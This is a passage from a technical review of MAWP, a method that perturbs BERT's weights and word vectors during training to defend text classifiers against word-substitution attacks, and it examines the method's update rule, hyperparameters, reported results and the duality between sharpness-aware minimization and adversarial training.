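Here $\eta$ is the relative size of one weight move, and $\tau$ is the learning rate, which was written $\eta$ in SAM's update. $K$ is the number of steps, $\alpha$ is the length of one word-vector step, and $\epsilon$ is the largest shift allowed. For each batch, MAWP does the following:

1. Copy the current weights, $w_0 = w$, set the running gradient $g_0$ to zero, and draw a random shift $\delta_0$ of the word vectors. Each entry of $\delta_0$ lies between $-\sigma/\sqrt{H}$ and $\sigma/\sqrt{H}$, where $H$ is the number of entries in a word vector (768 in the common version of BERT).

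2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current copy of the weights and move the copy up it:

$$d_k = \nabla_w L(w_k,\, x+\delta_k,\, y), \qquad v_k = \eta\,\|w_k\|\,\frac{d_k}{\|d_k\|}, \qquad w_{k+1} = w_k + v_k$$

3. Compute the gradient again at the moved weights and add its share to the running average:

$$g_{k+1} = g_k + \frac{1}{K}\,\nabla_w L(w_{k+1},\, x+\delta_k,\, y)$$

4. Move the word vectors up the loss as well, still at the moved weights:

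$$\delta_{k+1} = \Pi_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\left(\delta_k + \alpha\,\frac{\nabla_\delta L(w_{k+1},\, x+\delta_k,\, y)}{\|\nabla_\delta L(w_{k+1},\, x+\delta_k,\, y)\|}\right)$$

5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been $K$ rounds. Then add up the weight moves, $s = \sum_k v_k$, and blend the sum with the accumulated term $a$ from earlier batches:

$$a \leftarrow \Pi_{\|a\|\le\eta_2}\left(s + a\,\frac{\|s\|}{\|a\|+\epsilon_0}\right)$$

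Here $\eta_2$ caps the length of the result, and $\epsilon_0$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

6. Go back to the original weights and update them:

$$w \leftarrow w - \tau g_K - a$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{H}$ in step 1 keeps the length of each word's random shift at about $0.58\sigma$, whatever the dimension of the word vectors. As in FreeLB, one computation gives the gradients for both the weights and the word vectors in steps 3 and 4, so each round takes two gradient computations, one before the weight move and one after. If $\eta$ is zero, both the weight moves and the accumulated term vanish, and the algorithm becomes FreeLB.

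AWP finishes attacking the inputs before it moves the weights. MAWP moves the weights before each step on the word vectors, and $g_K$ averages the gradients from $K$ different pairs of shift and weights. The first pair combines the random shift with weights that have moved once, and the last combines the shift after $K-1$ steps with weights that have moved $K$ times.

Xu and colleagues leave open two details that could affect a reproduction. One is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. In FreeLB, Zhu and colleagues keep the same parts switched off throughout a batch, because otherwise each step would search for the worst shift for a slightly different network. Keeping them fixed matters more in MAWP, because the difference between the gradients before and after a tiny weight move could easily be smaller than the difference that a new dropout pattern makes.

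The other is the limit $\epsilon$ on the shift, for which Xu and colleagues give no value. Li and colleagues measured its effect on FreeLB. Accuracy under TextFooler was 30.5% with a limit of 0.01, 36.1% with 0.1 and 45.8% with 1. Removing the limit also gave 45.8%, because a shift that starts near zero and takes $t$ steps of length $\alpha$ can grow no longer than about $t\alpha$, which here was below 1. Unlike FreeLB++, MAWP keeps a limit in its formula, so a reproduction that chose $\epsilon$ badly could lose fifteen points of accuracy from that choice alone.

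### The last subtraction is a descent step

AWP's update also ends with a subtraction. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* writes it as

$$w \leftarrow (w+v) - \tau\,\nabla L(w+v) - v$$

where the two $v$'s cancel, so the subtraction only returns the weights to their starting point.

MAWP perturbs only copies of the weights, so its update starts from the original $w$. Subtracting $a$ therefore changes the trained weights permanently instead of undoing a perturbation. Each $v_k$ points in a direction that increases the loss, so $-a$ generally points in one that decreases it. This makes the "accumulated weight perturbation" a second step of gradient descent, added to the ordinary one.

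The formula probably means $w$ as written, not the moved weights $w_K$. Subtracting $s$ from $w_K$ would bring the weights back to the start, as in AWP, but MAWP subtracts $a$, which contains moves from earlier batches and has a cap, so it would not bring them back. The explanation by Xu and colleagues also fits a descent step. They observe that training can reuse the gradient from each weight perturbation by updating the weights in the opposite direction, and they describe a normalised version of it.

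Normalisation makes this step behave very differently from ordinary gradient descent. Take a classifier with two categories. Its loss on one text is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the margin, and the gradient is

$$\nabla_w L = -(1-p)\,\nabla_w m$$

where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. As the classifier grows more confident, $1-p$ shrinks and so does the ordinary step. At a margin of 2.75, $1-p$ is 0.06. At a margin of 6 it is 0.0025, so if $\nabla_w m$ has kept its length, the ordinary step is 24 times shorter. Dividing the gradient by its own length removes the factor:

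$$\frac{\nabla_w L}{\|\nabla_w L\|} = -\frac{\nabla_w m}{\|\nabla_w m\|}$$

The normalised step is as long at a margin of 6 as at 2.75, and continues to raise the margin after ordinary training has nearly stopped. Texts in a batch with a low $p$ still influence its direction most, but if $1-p$ falls by the same proportion for every text, the normalised step doesn't change. Such steps can make a model more confident without making it harder to fool.

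The weight moves inside the loop help the search for flat regions, while the step $-a$ uses the same gradients for a different purpose. Where the surface is flat, the gradient is small, so $\tau g_K$ almost vanishes, but $a$ can keep its full length. If $a$ points in much the same direction for successive batches, the steps will carry the weights all the way across the flat region.

### How the accumulated term resembles momentum

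Many training methods use momentum, which adds a fixed fraction of the previous step to each new one, so that steps in a consistent direction build up while random ones cancel. MAWP builds its accumulated term in a similar way, but first rescales the old term to the length of the new sum.

Suppose there are only two weights and the ten moves add up to $s = (3, 4)$, which has length 5. The term carried over from earlier batches is $a = (2, 0)$, and the cap is 2. MAWP stretches $a$ to the length of $s$, giving $(5, 0)$, and adds it to $s$. The sum is $(8, 4)$, which has length 8.9, so the cap shortens it to $(1.8, 0.9)$. The old and new directions influence the result equally, although $a$ was less than half as long as $s$.

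Because of this rescaling, the cap limits the length of the step without weakening the memory of its direction. Each new batch halves the share of any earlier batch in $a$ if successive sums point the same way, and multiplies it by 0.71 if they are at right angles. Either way, only the last dozen or so batches matter. MAWP also clears the memory at the start of every epoch.

Xu and colleagues tested the accumulation by training a variant that resets $a$ to zero before every batch. In that variant $a$ equals the capped sum $s$, and the update still subtracts it. Because both versions contain this descent step, the comparison measures only the value of accumulating $a$ across batches.

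### How far the weights move

Xu and colleagues use $\eta = 0.00001$, $\eta_2 = 0.00002$ and $K = 10$. They do not relate these numbers to the sizes that worked for images. The arithmetic that follows uses their settings and, where stated, some assumptions about BERT, but it is not from their paper.

The ten weight moves add up to at most

$$\|w_K - w\| \;\le\; \sum_{k=0}^{9} \eta\,\|w_k\| \;\le\; \left((1+\eta)^{10}-1\right)\|w\| \;\approx\; 0.0001\,\|w\|$$

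or a hundredth of one per cent of the length of the weight vector. They reach this only if all ten gradients point the same way. If the gradients were at right angles to one another, the total would be about 0.00003. The points at which MAWP computes its second gradients lie closer still, at most 0.000055 away on average.

AWP clearly helped image classifiers at relative sizes from 0.001 to 0.005, which is 10 to 50 times MAWP's maximum. By this comparison, MAWP's weight changes look too small to flatten the loss surface much. AWP divides its chosen size by the number of steps, so extra steps do not move the weights further, but MAWP does not, so its limit rises to 0.00015 when $K = 15$. Changing $K$ in MAWP therefore changes the strength of the weight perturbation as well as the search over word vectors.

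There are two reasons for caution about calling the moves negligible. AWP sets a limit for each layer, while MAWP's formula uses the length of the whole weight vector, so the move can concentrate in a few layers. A layer that accounts for a tenth of the total length could in principle move by 0.001 of its own length, the bottom of AWP's useful range. The absolute length of the move is also not especially small. If a typical one of BERT's 110 million weights is about 0.02, roughly the scale at which they start out before pre-training, the weight vector has a length of

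$$\sqrt{110{,}000{,}000} \times 0.02 \approx 200$$

MAWP's ten moves then add up to at most 0.02, not far below SAM's default of 0.05. Absolute lengths are a poor way to compare different networks, so this does not show that MAWP's moves are large enough. A plot of the loss against changes in the weights, like those for AWP, would have helped to show whether they are, but Xu and colleagues plotted the loss only against changes in the word vectors.

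They also used $\eta = 0.00001$ for the two baselines that add AWP to PGD and FreeLB, so those baselines do not show how AWP performs on text at the sizes that worked for images. The best size may well be smaller for a pre-trained language model than for an image classifier that starts from random weights, but Xu and colleagues report results for only one value.

### Two readings of the cap

The cap on the accumulated term is harder to interpret. The size of a weight move, $\eta$, is a fraction of the length of the weights, but the formula for the cap, $\|a\| \le \eta_2$, does not include $\|w\|$. Taken literally, then, $\eta_2 = 0.00002$ is an absolute length. If it is instead a fraction, like $\eta$, the cap is about 200 times larger, because BERT's weight vector is assumed to have a length of about 200.

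| | Cap relative to the weights | Cap as an absolute length |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest length of $a$ | 0.004 | 0.00002 |
| As a fraction of the weight vector's length | 0.00002 | 0.0000001 |
| As a fraction of the longest possible $s$ | 1/5 | 1/1,000 |
| Greatest total movement in 2,000 batches, as a share of the weight vector's length | 4% | 0.02% |

(Two thousand batches of 32 texts are about one pass over the 67,000 sentences of SST-2, the smallest in text length of the datasets that Xu and colleagues used. The batch size is an assumption.)

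On either reading, the cap will apply to almost every batch. Even if the ten moves are at right angles to one another, and their sum is at right angles to the carried-over term, the blend has a relative length of 0.000045, more than twice the looser cap. It would stay below the cap only if the moves largely cancelled. One reason Xu and colleagues give for accumulating gradients is that training should move the weights aggressively when successive gradients agree. The cap weakens this argument, because agreement then affects the direction of the step but hardly ever its length.

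The effect of the accumulated step also depends on the size of the ordinary training step taken with it. Xu and colleagues write the ordinary step as plain gradient descent and give neither an optimiser nor a learning rate. Developers usually fine-tune BERT with Adam, an optimiser that scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. At a common learning rate of 0.00002, Adam can move every weight by about that much, for a total step length of about 0.2, which is 50 times the relative cap and 10,000 times the absolute one. Under plain gradient descent at the same rate, a gradient of length 1 would produce a step of length 0.00002, which equals the absolute cap and is 200 times shorter than the relative one. The formula also does not multiply $a$ by the learning rate. If the learning rate falls towards zero late in training, as it does in many schedules, the accumulated step keeps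 its length and makes up a growing share of each update.

The relative reading is more plausible. Xu and colleagues describe $\eta$ and $\eta_2$ in parallel terms, as the sizes of the two perturbations, and choose values that differ only by a factor of two. An absolute cap would also make the step almost too small to record, changing an average weight by about 0.000000002 per batch, which is roughly the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 0.02. Yet Xu and colleagues report that the accumulation noticeably speeds up training, which a step of that size could hardly do.

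Xu and colleagues' code would show how they applied the cap, but their paper links only to two general tools, the Hugging Face Transformers library and the attack toolkit TextAttack. Its entry in the ACL Anthology, the archive of computational linguistics papers, lists no software either. The earlier benchmark by Li and colleagues, several of whom also worked on MAWP, has public code called TextDefender, but that code predates MAWP. Anyone who wants to reproduce MAWP has to choose an interpretation of the cap, a learning rate, and values for $\alpha$, $\sigma$ and $\epsilon$.

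## What the text method gained in experiments

On film reviews, MAWP gave higher accuracy under attack than any method Xu and colleagues compared it with. On news items, it did no better than FreeLB combined with ordinary AWP. The experiments do not show how much of the gain on film reviews comes from the search for flat regions and how much from the extra descent step at the end of each batch.

### Datasets, attacks and comparison methods

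Xu and colleagues fine-tuned all the models from BERT on SST-2 (single sentences from film reviews, favourable or unfavourable), AG News and IMDB. For comparison, they trained plain BERT and four existing defences. PGD, FreeLB++ and TA-VAT shift the word vectors, with TA-VAT tailoring the shift to each word. InfoBERT adds two information-theoretic penalties on the model's internal representations. They also trained PGD-AWP and FreeLB-AWP, which combine shifts of the word vectors with ordinary weight perturbation. All the adversarial methods took ten steps per batch.

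The scores under attack by TextFooler, BERT-Attack and TextBugger each come from 1,000 randomly chosen test texts, while clean accuracy comes from the whole test set. Each figure averages three training runs with different random starting points, but the paper doesn't report how much the runs varied. With 1,000 texts, chance in which texts are picked can move a score near 30% by almost three points either way, so a one-point lead is weak evidence that one method is better.

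Some comparison methods were probably tested on fewer than 1,000 texts per run. If three runs used 1,000 texts each, the average score must equal a whole number of texts out of 3,000. TA-VAT's score on SST-2 under TextFooler is 13.89%, but 416 texts would give 13.87% and 417 would give 13.90%. The score fits 125 out of 900, or 300 texts per run. Several other scores for TA-VAT and InfoBERT fail the same check, as do most of the comparison scores for TextBugger on IMDB. The TextFooler scores in the table below all pass it.

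### Limits on the attacker

Xu and colleagues ran each attack twice, once with its default settings and once with four limits taken from Li and colleagues. The limits are needed because an attacker who can change any number of words can also change the meaning, and then a changed answer is not a mistake. Most attacks do not cap the number of changed words, and some replace every word in a sentence if necessary.

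One limit requires the altered text to stay close in meaning to the original. A separate network, the Universal Sentence Encoder, turns both texts into vectors, and the cosine of the angle between them must be at least 0.84. Another limit allows at most 50 synonyms per word. When Li and colleagues lengthened the synonym list on AG News, accuracy under attack fell until the list reached about 50 words, then levelled off. Longer lists also contain more words that are not really synonyms.

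The attacker may also change at most 20% of the words on SST-2, 30% on AG News and 10% on IMDB. That is about 13 words in an average AG News item of 44 words and 21 in an average IMDB review of 208. Finally, the number of queries may not exceed 50 times the number of words in the text. A greedy search that replaces each word at most once needs little more than that, so the query budget mainly limits slower searches such as genetic algorithms.

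The table gives accuracy under TextFooler, in per cent, with the attack's default settings and with the four limits.

| Method | SST-2, default | SST-2, limits | AG News, default | AG News, limits | IMDB, default | IMDB, limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 11.77 | 19.93 | 14.20 | 23.90 | 8.53 | 26.90 |
| FreeLB++ | 13.33 | 33.83 | 28.20 | 47.60 | 15.80 | 48.20 |
| FreeLB-AWP | 14.80 | 35.37 | 32.03 | 51.57 | 18.80 | 49.23 |
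| MAWP | 31.30 | 41.47 | 31.37 | 50.70 | 35.97 | 58.40 |

The limits help the other defences much more than they help MAWP. MAWP's lead over FreeLB-AWP shrinks from 16.5 points to 6.1 on SST-2 and from 17.2 to 9.2 on IMDB. The SST-2 lead falls by more than half, though Xu and colleagues call the reduction slight. The smaller leads are the better measure of the method's value, because some of the texts that break the limits have changed meaning, and keeping the original answer on those should not count as a success.

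The limits do not weaken every attack. Under TextBugger, plain BERT's accuracy on SST-2 fell from 28.00% to 21.63%, and the average number of queries rose from 52 to 100. TextBugger normally tries only a few neighbours per word, so a shared setting of 50 synonyms probably widened its search.

### No gain on news, and no record for clean accuracy

On AG News, MAWP and FreeLB-AWP differ by less than one point under all three attacks, with or without limits. MAWP has the best score in only one of the six comparisons, by 0.14 points. The query counts are also nearly equal: TextFooler with default settings used 424 queries per text against MAWP and 425 against FreeLB-AWP. What MAWP adds to FreeLB-AWP had almost no effect here, and Xu and colleagues do not explain why it helps so much on film reviews. The two datasets where it helped have two categories each, while AG News has four, but three datasets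 are too few to show that this matters.

FreeLB++ might also have done better on AG News with more than ten steps. With 30 steps, it scored 51.5% in the benchmark of Li and colleagues, slightly above MAWP's 50.70% under the limited TextFooler.

MAWP does not have the highest clean accuracy on any of the three datasets, although Xu and colleagues claim in their abstract that it yields "the highest accuracy on both clean and adversarial examples". Its clean accuracy on SST-2 is 91.96%, below plain BERT (92.24%) and InfoBERT (93.14%). On AG News it is 95.23%, against 95.33% for FreeLB++, and on IMDB 93.24%, against 93.31%. These gaps are small, and in the body of the paper Xu and colleagues more accurately call the clean results comparable.

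### Longer searches against MAWP

MAWP also made attacks on IMDB much longer. Under the limits, TextFooler used an average of 2,523 queries per review against MAWP and 897 against FreeLB-AWP. Part of the increase must come from longer individual searches, because nine more failures per hundred reviews could not nearly triple the average on their own, even though failed searches use more queries than successful ones.

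Under the default settings, without the limits, the two query counts were much closer, at 1,594 and 1,354, so the limits shortened the search against FreeLB-AWP and lengthened it against MAWP. The attack discards swaps that don't lower the probability of the correct class, so these don't count towards the 10% of words it may change. If many swaps leave MAWP's probability unchanged, the attack uses up its allowance slowly and works through far more of the review. Xu and colleagues take a high number of queries as a sign that a model is harder to break. They may be right, but the probability may instead be so close to one that the attacker cannot tell which swaps do damage.

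### Which part of the method does the work

Ordinary AWP adds little on text at the size used here. FreeLB-AWP beats FreeLB++ by about two points on average across the three datasets and six attack settings, similar to AWP's gain over early stopping on images. The results vary more when AWP is added to PGD. On AG News, it lowered accuracy in five of the six settings, for example from 30.43% to 28.53% under TextFooler with default settings. It made little difference on SST-2, but on IMDB it raised accuracy in all six settings, by as much as nine points under the limited BERT-Attack.

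On the film reviews, MAWP beats FreeLB-AWP by almost nine points on average. The accumulated term, the step that MAWP subtracts from the weights after each batch, may explain the difference. To test this, Xu and colleagues used SST-2 to train a variant "without accumulation", which discards the moves from earlier batches. They tracked its accuracy under TextFooler for about 40 epochs.

Full MAWP reached a given accuracy in fewer epochs than the variant without memory across batches. But that variant also beat both FreeLB++ and FreeLB-AWP, especially after the tenth epoch, so memory is not the main source of the gain. As described, the variant keeps the normalised descent step, which FreeLB-AWP lacks, so that step is the most likely source.

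The comparison cannot prove this, because it covers only one dataset and one attack. FreeLB-AWP is also described only as the same algorithm with AWP in place of the new weight perturbation, so it is unclear whether it moves its weights once per batch or before each of the ten steps on the word vectors. If it moves them once, the gain could instead come from interleaving the two searches. The descent step also made no difference on AG News, which is evidence against a simple explanation based on that step.

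Testing two more models would help settle the matter: MAWP without the final subtraction, and FreeLB++ with the subtraction but no weight moves during the search for harmful word vectors. If the second model alone came close to 31% on SST-2, the search for flat regions would explain little of the gain.

### Training length as a rival explanation

The accuracy curves also show that the ranking depends on when training stops. FreeLB++ lost accuracy towards the end, while FreeLB-AWP was still improving after 35 epochs. This fits results on images, where AWP delays robust overfitting. Xu and colleagues do not state how many epochs they trained for in their main experiments, so part of MAWP's lead could come from learning faster within a fixed training time.

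Training for more epochs can improve robustness more than MAWP did in any experiment. *Synonym-unaware Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Liu and He, 2025) presents FAT, which perturbs only the word vectors. It takes a single gradient step per text, starting from the direction that did harm in the previous epoch. On IMDB under TextFooler, FAT's accuracy was 37.8% after 10 epochs and 70.8% after 30. On AG News, the same increase in epochs raised it from 37.1% to 62.3%. With 30 epochs on IMDB, PGD did about as well as FAT but took roughly three times as long.

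Longer training does not always help. In *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models*, Zhu and Rao (2023) trained BERT on SST-2 for 100 epochs with FreeLB, TA-VAT and InfoBERT. The loss on attacked training texts soon approached zero, while the loss on attacked test texts kept rising. Their attack moves word vectors instead of swapping words, so the result is not directly comparable with FAT's. But it is consistent with the late decline of FreeLB++ in the MAWP experiments, and suggests that more epochs alone would not have closed the gap on SST-2.

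### The number of steps

The number of steps $K$ matters for both methods. On SST-2 under the limited TextFooler, accuracy in per cent was:

| $K$ | FreeLB++ | MAWP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24.67 | 30.27 |
| 5 | 27.53 | 36.80 |
| 10 | 33.83 | 42.60 |
| 15 | 36.20 | 38.43 |

MAWP performs best at ten steps, which Xu and colleagues used for every method in the main comparison, while FreeLB++ is still improving at fifteen. With each method at its best number of steps, MAWP's lead would be 6.4 points instead of 8.8. Xu and colleagues state that MAWP wins at every number of steps under all three attacks, but at fifteen steps FreeLB++ leads under TextBugger, with 37.40% against 36.80%.

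These figures supposedly come from the validation set, the texts reserved for choosing settings. Yet at ten steps, FreeLB++ has exactly the same scores under all three attacks as in the main results on the test set. Such a match is very unlikely unless the texts were the same. If so, $K$ was chosen using the test set, which would favour MAWP a little.

Xu and colleagues explain the decline at fifteen steps by plotting the loss as the word vectors move in two random directions. More steps widened the region of low loss for both methods. They argue that a model can become too smooth and stop distinguishing texts that really differ. Clean accuracy did fall between three and fifteen steps, from 92.53% for both methods to 91.21% for MAWP and 91.14% for FreeLB++. In 2025, *Adaptive Adversarial Training for Balancing Model Robustness and Standard Performance* reported a related trade-off between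 clean and robust accuracy on SST-2 as PGD took longer steps. MAWP's decline may also have a second cause, because each extra step moves the weights further.

### Distances inside the network

To see how the defence works inside the network, Xu and colleagues compared each layer's output for an original text $x$ and an altered text $\hat{x}$. TextFooler had brought $\hat{x}$ close to the point where the answer would change, without changing it. For layer $j$ they averaged the layer's output into one vector $h^j$ and measured

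$$G(x,\hat{x}) = \frac{\|h^j(x)-h^j(\hat{x})\|}{\|h^j(x)\|}$$

When every model was given the same altered texts, made by attacking plain BERT, the distances at the word vectors were nearly equal for all models except InfoBERT. In the deeper layers the distances differed more between models, and models with higher accuracy under attack had smaller distances, especially in the last few layers. This does little to explain why the models differ, because the last layers determine the answer, so a model that keeps its answer is likely to change less there.

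A second test used altered texts produced by attacking each model separately, and MAWP again had relatively small distances. Xu and colleagues count this as further evidence of resistance, but it could mean the opposite. If $\hat{x}$ is close to changing a model's answer, a small distance means that a small internal change is enough to change the answer. If the attack stopped making progress before it came close, the distance reflects the failed search. Neither test separates the effect of the weight perturbation from that of the final descent step.

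### Weight perturbation without adversarial inputs

A later experiment avoids that confusion by using SAM alone, with unaltered texts and no second descent step. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024) fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, for three epochs on short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. It tested the model against two attacks, PSO, which searches with a swarm of candidate texts, and IGA, which uses a genetic algorithm. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better.

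| Training | Clean accuracy | PSO success | IGA success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.4 | 22.7 | 84.1 |
| SAM | 84.6 | 17.1 | 74.5 |
| With added IGA examples | 84.0 | 22.1 | 71.7 |
| With added PSO examples | 83.8 | 16.9 | 86.8 |
| With added TextFooler examples | 83.6 | 21.1 | 72.9 |

SAM raised accuracy under the IGA attack from about 13% to 22%. For both IGA and PSO, training on examples from the same attack did slightly better, but training on examples from one attack did not always help against the other, and PSO examples made the model *more* vulnerable to IGA. SAM helped against both attacks without training on examples from either.

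This is the clearest evidence that weight perturbation by itself can help a text classifier, though it comes from one small model and one dataset. The weight change here had a length of 0.05, at least twice MAWP's likely maximum, which is another hint that MAWP's weight changes may be too small.

### Later defences and the lack of a replication

No one seems to have independently replicated MAWP, and the later defence papers where a replication might be expected leave it out of their comparisons. Yang and colleagues compare FAT with PGD, TA-VAT, InfoBERT and Flooding-X. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compares its own method, PURE, with nine earlier defences, none of which perturbs weights. PURE finds the direction in which a text's word representations vary most, removes that direction from BERT's last layer, and then trains the model in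 the ordinary way.

The reported gains under TextFooler with default settings are as follows, again as accuracy in per cent:

| Defence | Dataset | Plain BERT in the same paper | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAWP | SST-2 | 11.77 | 31.30 |
| PURE | SST-2 | 6.32 | 30.37 |
| MAWP | AG News | 14.20 | 31.37 |
| FAT | AG News | 20.5 | 62.3 |
| MAWP | IMDB | 8.53 | 35.97 |
| FAT | IMDB | 24.5 | 70.8 |

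PURE matches MAWP on SST-2 without perturbing inputs or weights, and FAT gains far more than MAWP on the other two datasets. The last column supports only rough comparisons, because plain BERT's scores on IMDB differ by 16 points between two papers that both used TextFooler's default settings. With the four limits in place, plain BERT scored 10.3% on IMDB in the benchmark of Li and colleagues and 26.90% in the MAWP experiments, even though the two papers share several authors. Differences in how the plain model was trained or attacked can therefore change its score by as much as MAWP's lead over FreeLB-AWP.

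In PURE's tests on the full SST-2 test set, PGD scored 12.63% and FreeLB 10.76%, close to the scores of PGD and FreeLB++ in the MAWP experiments. Both sets of results show that ordinary adversarial training gains very little on that dataset when the attacker faces no limits. MAWP's 31.30% is much higher, which makes a replication more valuable.

Flooding, which stops the training loss from falling below a chosen level, gave little or no benefit on its own when others tested it. In the original tests, its reported accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler was 40.5%, against 24.5% for plain BERT. Zhu and Rao tried it on SST-2 at three levels. Two lowered accuracy under attack, and the third raised it only from 7.00% to 7.49%. In PURE's comparison, flooding scored 4.12%, two points below plain BERT. However, it reduced robust overfitting when Zhu and Rao combined it with adversarial training.

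## Why resisting weight changes might help against changed inputs

SAM made DistilBERT harder to attack even though it never altered the training texts. The usual explanation is that each layer of a network multiplies its input by its weights, so a change to either can have the same effect on the product. This duality argument is exact for one layer and one input. It becomes weaker with many inputs, several layers or large changes, such as replacing a word.

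### Two ways to change the same output

*On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* considers a linear layer, which turns its input $x$ into $Wx$, where $W$ is the layer's matrix of weights. Shifting the input by $\delta$ or the weights by $\Delta$ gives

$$W(x+\delta) = Wx + W\delta, \qquad (W+\Delta)x = Wx + \Delta x$$

Later layers receive only the result, so if training teaches them to tolerate the extra term $\Delta x$ from a weight change, they may also tolerate the term $W\delta$ from an input change. The paper offers this as an intuition, but two other papers make parts of it precise.

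Feng, Zhang and Tu (2022), in *Activity-weight duality in feed forward neural networks reveals two co-determinants for generalization*, derive the smallest weight change that has exactly the same effect as a given input change:

$$\Delta = \frac{(W\delta)\,x^{\top}}{\|x\|^2}$$

Suppose a layer has one output and weights $(3, 4)$. For the input $(1, 2)$, it gives 11. Shifting the input to $(1.1, 2)$ raises the output to 11.3, and so does shifting the weights to $(3.06, 4.12)$ instead. The weight change is 2.7% of the length of the weight vector, while the input change is 4.5% of the length of the input.

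The equivalent weight change depends on the input. For the input $(2, -1)$, the change from $(3, 4)$ to $(3.06, 4.12)$ has no effect, because the two adjustments cancel. An attacker chooses a separate change for each text, whereas SAM and AWP use one weight change for a whole batch. A single weight change can reproduce separate changes to several inputs, but it has to be longer. If 100 inputs are at right angles to one another and each needs a weight change of the same length, the combined change is ten times as long as each individual one.

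Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, compare slopes instead of particular changes. If $f$ is the output of a network and $W_1$ its first layer of weights, then

$$\|\nabla_x f\| \;\le\; \frac{\|W_1\|}{\|x\|}\, \|\nabla_{W_1} f\|$$

Here $\|W_1\|$ is the largest factor by which the first layer can lengthen a vector. If a network's output changes little under small changes to its first layer, it therefore also changes little under small changes to its input, unless $W_1$ is very large or $x$ is very small. When a network fits its training data perfectly under a squared-error loss, this relation means that flatness limits the average input slope at the training points. Ma and Ying also measured both slopes in a fully connected network and a convolutional one, trained on small pictures with various learning rates and batch sizes, and found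 that the two slopes rose and fell together.

The slope result covers small changes near the training data. Feng and colleagues' formula covers changes of any size, but it assumes that no connection bypasses the layer. In BERT, connections bypass every attention and feed-forward block, and each attention block multiplies the same input by three different matrices. Changing one matrix therefore cannot exactly reproduce the effect of changing the input.

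### One robust feature and many weak ones

*On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* analyses a classifier simple enough to solve by hand, to find out what kind of model each training method favours. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One robust feature $x_1$ equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. The other $n$ features are weak, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small. An attacker can shift every weak feature by up to $\epsilon$ but cannot usefully change $x_1$.

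The classifier adds the weak features to $w_1 x_1$ and outputs the sign of the total. Its reliance on the robust feature is $W_R = w_1/n$, the weight of that feature divided by the combined weight of the others.

Take $p = 0.9$, $n = 100$, $\eta = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$. The robust feature is right nine times as often as it is wrong, which is worth $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ units of evidence on a logarithmic scale. Each unit in the sum of the weak features is worth $2\eta = 0.2$. The most accurate classifier therefore counts the robust feature as much as 11 units of that sum:

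$$w_1 = \frac{\ln p - \ln(1-p)}{2\eta} \approx 11, \qquad W_R \approx 0.11$$

Under attack, every weak feature shifts by 0.05 towards the wrong answer, so its mean falls from 0.1 to 0.05 and it provides half as much evidence. Adversarial training replaces $\eta$ in the formula with $\eta - \epsilon$, which doubles $w_1$ to 22.

SAM instead chooses the $w_1$ that gives the best accuracy after the most harmful shift of $w_1$ by up to $\epsilon$. Accuracy as a function of $w_1$ has a single peak at 11 and falls more steeply below the peak than above it. The chosen $w_1$ is therefore above the peak, where a shift in either direction does equal harm. This moves $w_1$ in the same direction as adversarial training, but the effect is tiny. The paper approximates it as multiplying $W_R$ by $1 + \frac{2}{3}\epsilon^2$, a rise of 0.17%.

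Even that figure is too high. The paper's proof uses the factor $e^{-w^2}$ where the model gives $e^{-w^2/2n}$, and with the correct factor the relative gain is $\epsilon^2/(3n)$, or 0.0008%. Working out the accuracies from the model gives this comparison:

| Training | $W_R$ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.110 | 93.0% | 87.8% |
| SAM | 0.110 | 93.0% | 87.8% |
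| Adversarial | 0.220 | 91.1% | 90.1% |

To double $w_1$ as adversarial training does, SAM would have to allow shifts of about 18, which is more than the weight itself. The analysis also fixes the weights of the weak features at 1. Without that restriction, training could multiply all the weights by a large number, which would leave every answer the same and make a shift of 0.05 harmless. In this model, SAM and adversarial training can favour the same features, but the effect is far too small to explain what SAM achieves in real networks.

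### SAM alone on images

The paper's image experiments show much larger gains. The networks are 18-layer residual networks trained on CIFAR-100, and the attack is AutoAttack with a limit of 32/255 on the total length of the change. Here SGD is ordinary stochastic gradient descent, and $\rho$ is the length of SAM's weight change. Accuracy is in per cent:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
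|---|---|---|
| Adam | 76.0 | 3.4 |
| SGD | 76.5 | 11.4 |
| SAM, $\rho = 0.4$ | 78.7 | 25.4 |
| SAM, $\rho = 0.5$ | 77.8 | 30.1 |
| Adversarial, total change up to 16/255 | 74.3 | 57.9 |
| Adversarial, total change up to 128/255 | 64.2 | 57.5 |
| Adversarial, change per colour value up to 8/255 | 58.3 | 52.4 |

In the main comparison, SAM reaches 25.4% and Adam 3.4%. Part of that gap comes from the choice of optimiser, since SGD alone reaches 11.4%. SAM still more than doubles SGD's figure and improves clean accuracy by two points. As with AWP, hidden gradients are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the gain appears under AutoAttack.

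However, the attack is mild. Spread evenly over an image, a total change of 32/255 alters each colour value by only about 0.6 on the scale from 0 to 255, whereas the usual limit per value is 8. An earlier version of the work, *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Wei, Zhu and Zhang, 2023), reports that SAM raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 13.6% to 28.3% when each colour value could change by at most 1. At a limit of 2, SAM raised accuracy from 1.7% to only 6.5%, while adversarial training reached about 50%.

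The paper recommends SAM where clean accuracy matters most, because adversarial training can lower it by 12 to 18 points. But most of that loss comes from training against attacks much stronger than the test attack. With a limit of 16/255, adversarial training loses only two points of clean accuracy compared with SGD and is almost 28 points more accurate under attack than the better SAM model. A developer who expects only mild attacks could choose mild adversarial training instead of SAM, though this takes more computation.

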